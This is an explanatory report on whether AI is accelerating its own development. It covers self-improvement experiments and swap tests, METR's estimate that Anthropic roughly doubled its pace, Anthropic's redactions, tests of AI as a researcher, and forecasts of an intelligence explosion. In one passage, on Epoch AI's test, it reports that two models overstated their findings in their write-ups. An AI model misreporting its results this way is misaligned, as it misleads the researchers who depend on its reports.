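Peter Bentley, the professor of digital biology who said that a self-improving system would have to enhance its own hardware, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training lead towards recursive self-improvement. He points out that programs that refine themselves in response to feedback, such as those in evolutionary computation, have existed for decades. He thinks it is much harder for a program to do the research that creates a more powerful successor, without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure.

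Bentley is right about the human expertise, because people chose the goal and supplied the starting code in all of these systems, and they nearly always wrote the test. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, makes a similar point in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Yang says people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that the real gap is checking whether the result is any good.

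The point that all these systems ran on chips that people made is weaker, because a program can still get better at research using the chips it has. It might then run short of computing power, but the same question arises for the software loop in general.

Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, thinks the remaining problems are solvable. In July 2026 he put the chance of a self-improving AI at 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

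### Whether any system has shown compounding gains

Gains compound if each version is better than the last at producing further improvements. A graph of a system's scores can't show whether this is happening. Suppose an early version raises the score by 2 points and a later one raises it by 5. The later version may be better at finding improvements, or improvements may have become easier to find. Gains may also shrink while the versions get better at finding improvements, because the remaining problems are harder.

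Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test" to separate these explanations. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same program and the same budget, then compare the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment with a frozen editor was not quite a swap test, because the two runs were soon working on different agents. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four of those had run a swap test with matched budgets.

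One of the four, MetaRSI (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*), can change a model's training data, its weights and the code around it, and can also revise how it proposes these changes. The same model does all the work, so the gains can't come from a stronger model teaching it.

*Hyperagents* isn't among the four because its main experiment moved the improver to a new subject together with the agent it had been improving. But a version dated November 2026 also tests the improver alone. AIDE² also has a swap test, but it compares one of the improved agents with the engineers' agent that created it.

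| System | What the test measured | Earlier or original improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI | Points added to the same system | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Hyperagents | Gain in accuracy at grading mathematics, after 50 rounds | 0 | 0.62 |
| AIDE² | Research score after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |

MetaRSI and *Hyperagents* provide evidence that a system can make its own improver better at least once. The hyperagent result looks impressive partly because the starting agent again gave its answers in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix this within 50 rounds. In a longer experiment, systems that began with the original improver and could edit it for 200 rounds reached an accuracy of 0.61. Those that began with the better improver reached 0.64, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The better improver therefore saved a lot of time early on but may not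 have raised the final accuracy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

No published system has shown compounding gains. To show them, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each improver beat the one before. Chen and colleagues list two studies that compared improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting program. The later improvers did better, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal.

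Gains in these experiments often fade within a few rounds. In one system that trains models to read heart recordings, the average gain on seven outside tests fell from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Gains might still compound in a larger system, or in one that can also retrain the model doing the research, but testing for this is expensive. Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE²'s swap test three times with each improver. They called the comparison inconclusive because the results varied so much between runs, and judged that a decisive version would cost too much.

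## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

Evidence from inside AI companies covers far more research than these experiments, but it has no control group working without AI. The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase.

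METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with internal figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

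### How METR estimated the speed-up

The part of the estimate that outsiders can see comes from an index. Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version for Claude. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and got a speed-up of 1.9. A change from 10 points a year to 19, for example, would give that figure. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years of its earlier progress in one year.

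The figure depends on which models count and how one draws the lines.

| Calculation | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, from Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate, before the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
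| METR's full range of alternative calculations | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (possibly 1.3 or 3) |

Anthropic gave the figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the whole increase to a single jump at Claude Mythos.

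Ord still gives weight to that jump. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time gain. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but both claims can be true, since compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who reports the exchange, also includes a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in the public version. That may well be right, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check part of the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

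METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than theirs. In the second case, rivals' inflated scores would make the industry's earlier progress look too fast, and 1.4 would be too low.

The index also has no natural unit, so 10 points near the top may not represent the same progress as 10 points lower down. METR says that the index may exaggerate improvement in messier work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also understate progress, because models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. METR notes that the rise in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI began solving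 problems over the same period that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of it comes from AI

Only part of METR's reasoning for the 80 percent is public. Some of it rules out other causes of the acceleration. Compute had not started growing faster, and according to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, because progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours by itself. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas a great deal, and one said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

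Ruling out other causes works only if no cause is missing from the list. A new training method that kept producing gains for a year would look much like help from AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain.

The percentage is also easy to misread as AI's share of all current progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI's additional help. That help then accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40 percent of Anthropic's current progress. At the low and high ends of METR's range for the speed-up, the same calculation gives 18 and 53 percent.

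AI still contributes mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly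 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full.

The reason is plausible, since a list of what worked at Anthropic would help any competitor. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several reasonable interpretations. But withholding it leaves the public dependent on the judgement of a few people. METR disclosed that one of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

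In an August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

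The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had promised stricter security and monitoring once AI helped it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

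### Why a twelvefold gain counts for little

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort.

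People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed programmers up. By then the trial had become unreliable because some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of it, which probably hid part of the gain.

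Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce a type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No company would have paid for four years of that work, so its value was presumably much less than that of four years of an engineer's time.

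When AI speeds up one person's work, the company also doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the week on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest on meetings, reviews and waiting for results. The engineer finishes the whole week's work only 1.6 times as fast. If many people then have to wait for the same chips, the company gains even less.

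These doubts also apply to earlier surveys. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated how much Mythos Preview had raised their output, and the median estimate was about fourfold. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

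### What the company's own figures measure

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By August, according to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

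None of these figures measures how fast AI development is progressing. Claude's share of the code doesn't show how long the next model took to build. If a laboratory's progress depended on its supply of chips, Claude could write every line of its code and the next model would arrive no sooner. The amount of code doesn't measure its usefulness, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code also created a new delay, because people couldn't review it as quickly as Claude wrote it.

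If Claude completes a quarter of all research projects and people complete as many as before, total output rises by only a third. It rises by less if supervising Claude takes time away from other projects, or if Claude gets the easier ones.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code had increased research output. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one. In the spring of 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times.

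Doubling each researcher's output would not double progress, because researchers repeat one another's work. If doubling research labour yields 1.5 times as much research, as in an earlier example, the search for better methods would be about 1.5 times as fast with Kwa's minimum and more than four times as fast with a true twelvefold gain. METR's central figures imply that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, much closer to Kwa's minimum than to what employees report.

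### How well AI does research by itself

Tests of AI as a researcher give very uneven results. Some of the best results come from Anthropic, which asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean real training runs get 52 times faster.

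In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

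*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they run them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed and interpreted the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best models at that time would have been well behind the best experts.

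Inventing a method is harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

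In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is probably the study that Salvaggio cited, in which agents failed to notice when they needed to start over. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly, though they are also the most likely to notice its flaws.

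| Test | What people supplied | What AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Working code and a score | Improve the code | 52-fold speed-up, against 4-fold for a person |
| Weak model supervising a strong one | The problem and a score | Invent and test methods | 97 percent of the gap, against 23 percent |
| TasteVal | The tasks and a coding agent | Choose and interpret experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
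| Epoch AI | The goal and compute | Invent a training method | 15 and 2 percent of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | Do the whole project | Both results rejected |

AI does best when it can run many trials against a clear score, and worst when it also has to judge whether the whole project has succeeded. The tests also used different models, so Epoch AI's results and TasteVal's may differ partly because Opus 5.5 is a better researcher than Sol or Fable 5.

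AI can double the speed of research without having any good ideas of its own. Suppose a team has ten ideas a week but can test only five, and one idea in fifty leads to a real improvement. The team finds an improvement every ten weeks on average. If AI writes the code and runs the tests, the team can test all ten ideas and find an improvement every five weeks. Testing faster than that wouldn't help, because the team would have no more ideas to test. To speed up research further, the AI would need to supply good ideas of its own or help people have better ones.

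There is some evidence that Claude can help researchers decide what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models for the next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how the session had ended. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, and that of Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier, 51 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human chose badly. At 127 other moments, where the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude might therefore rescue some stalled projects without having better judgement than researchers overall.

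Anthropic argues that Claude can speed up AI research even if people still set the direction. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. One person could direct far more of this work than before if Claude did the rest. That would explain a large speed-up, but the pace would depend on how much work each person can direct.

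### A single speed-up or a loop

A self-improvement loop would speed up AI progress, but so would a single good tool. If every engineer got a coding agent and the agents never improved, progress might double in speed and then continue at the new rate, whereas in a loop the pace would keep rising.

METR's public figures compare only two periods, so they show one change of pace and can't distinguish these cases. Epoch AI looked for continuing acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of AI capability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, which describe a single change of pace, apparently caused by the arrival of reasoning models. This doesn't rule out a loop, because a curve that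 has only just begun to bend is hard to tell from two straight lines.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index of capability could accelerate in the same way if developers moved their effort towards the kinds of task that improve fastest.

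Not every speed-up from AI is recursive. Development can also go faster for a while without agents building better agents, for example because staff learn to get more out of the same model or because a company spends ten times as much on running agents.

To detect a loop, one would measure how long a research team takes to halve the compute needed for a given result with help from each successive model, while holding staff, chips and spending on agents constant. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) similarly defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. The figures below are invented.

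| Model helping the team | Months to halve the compute: single speed-up | Months to halve the compute: loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| First | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |

A swap test, in which every model starts with the same training methods, would show whether later models are better researchers. If each model instead starts where the previous one stopped, the results show whether models are improving faster than the remaining problems get harder, which an intelligence explosion requires. TasteVal has done something like a swap test for one part of research. Anthropic has records relevant to the second question, but the material it removed from METR's report includes its estimates of algorithmic progress.

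METR thinks the speed-up could be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. It saw no serious obstacle for the next year. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study as more data arrived, and it says it isn't confident in its assessment.

### Forecasts

Suppose AI would have needed ten more years to match the best human AI researchers at the pace of 2024 and early 2025. If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, it would need five years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the original, it would need two and a half. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate could therefore expect either result.

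The forecasts below come from people who follow this evidence closely. Clark posted his before METR's study, according to Futunn, an investors' news service. Rodriguez reports Shlegeris's. Patel's are from *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later.

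| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, 4 May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | By the end of 2028 | 60 percent |
| Buck Shlegeris, after METR's study | AI companies build superintelligence | Within a year | About one in three |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Expects it |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it |
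| Ege Erdil, 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20 percent |
| Ege Erdil, 27 November 2026 | Full automation | By 2040 | 50 percent |

Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, had come to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about how well AI can solve problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is less informative about choosing a research direction, where Epoch AI's test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues found the models weakest.

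Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The calculation assumes that the last projects will be as easy to hand over as the first. Companies usually hand over the easiest work first, so Claude's share could start growing more slowly well before it reaches 100 percent, unless the models' judgement improves as quickly as their coding has.

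Some of these forecasts conflict even after allowing for their different definitions. Shlegeris gives a higher chance of superintelligence within one year than Erdil gives of an intelligence explosion within about two years. Erdil's own forecasts range widely, from a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 to an even chance that full automation takes until 2040 or longer.
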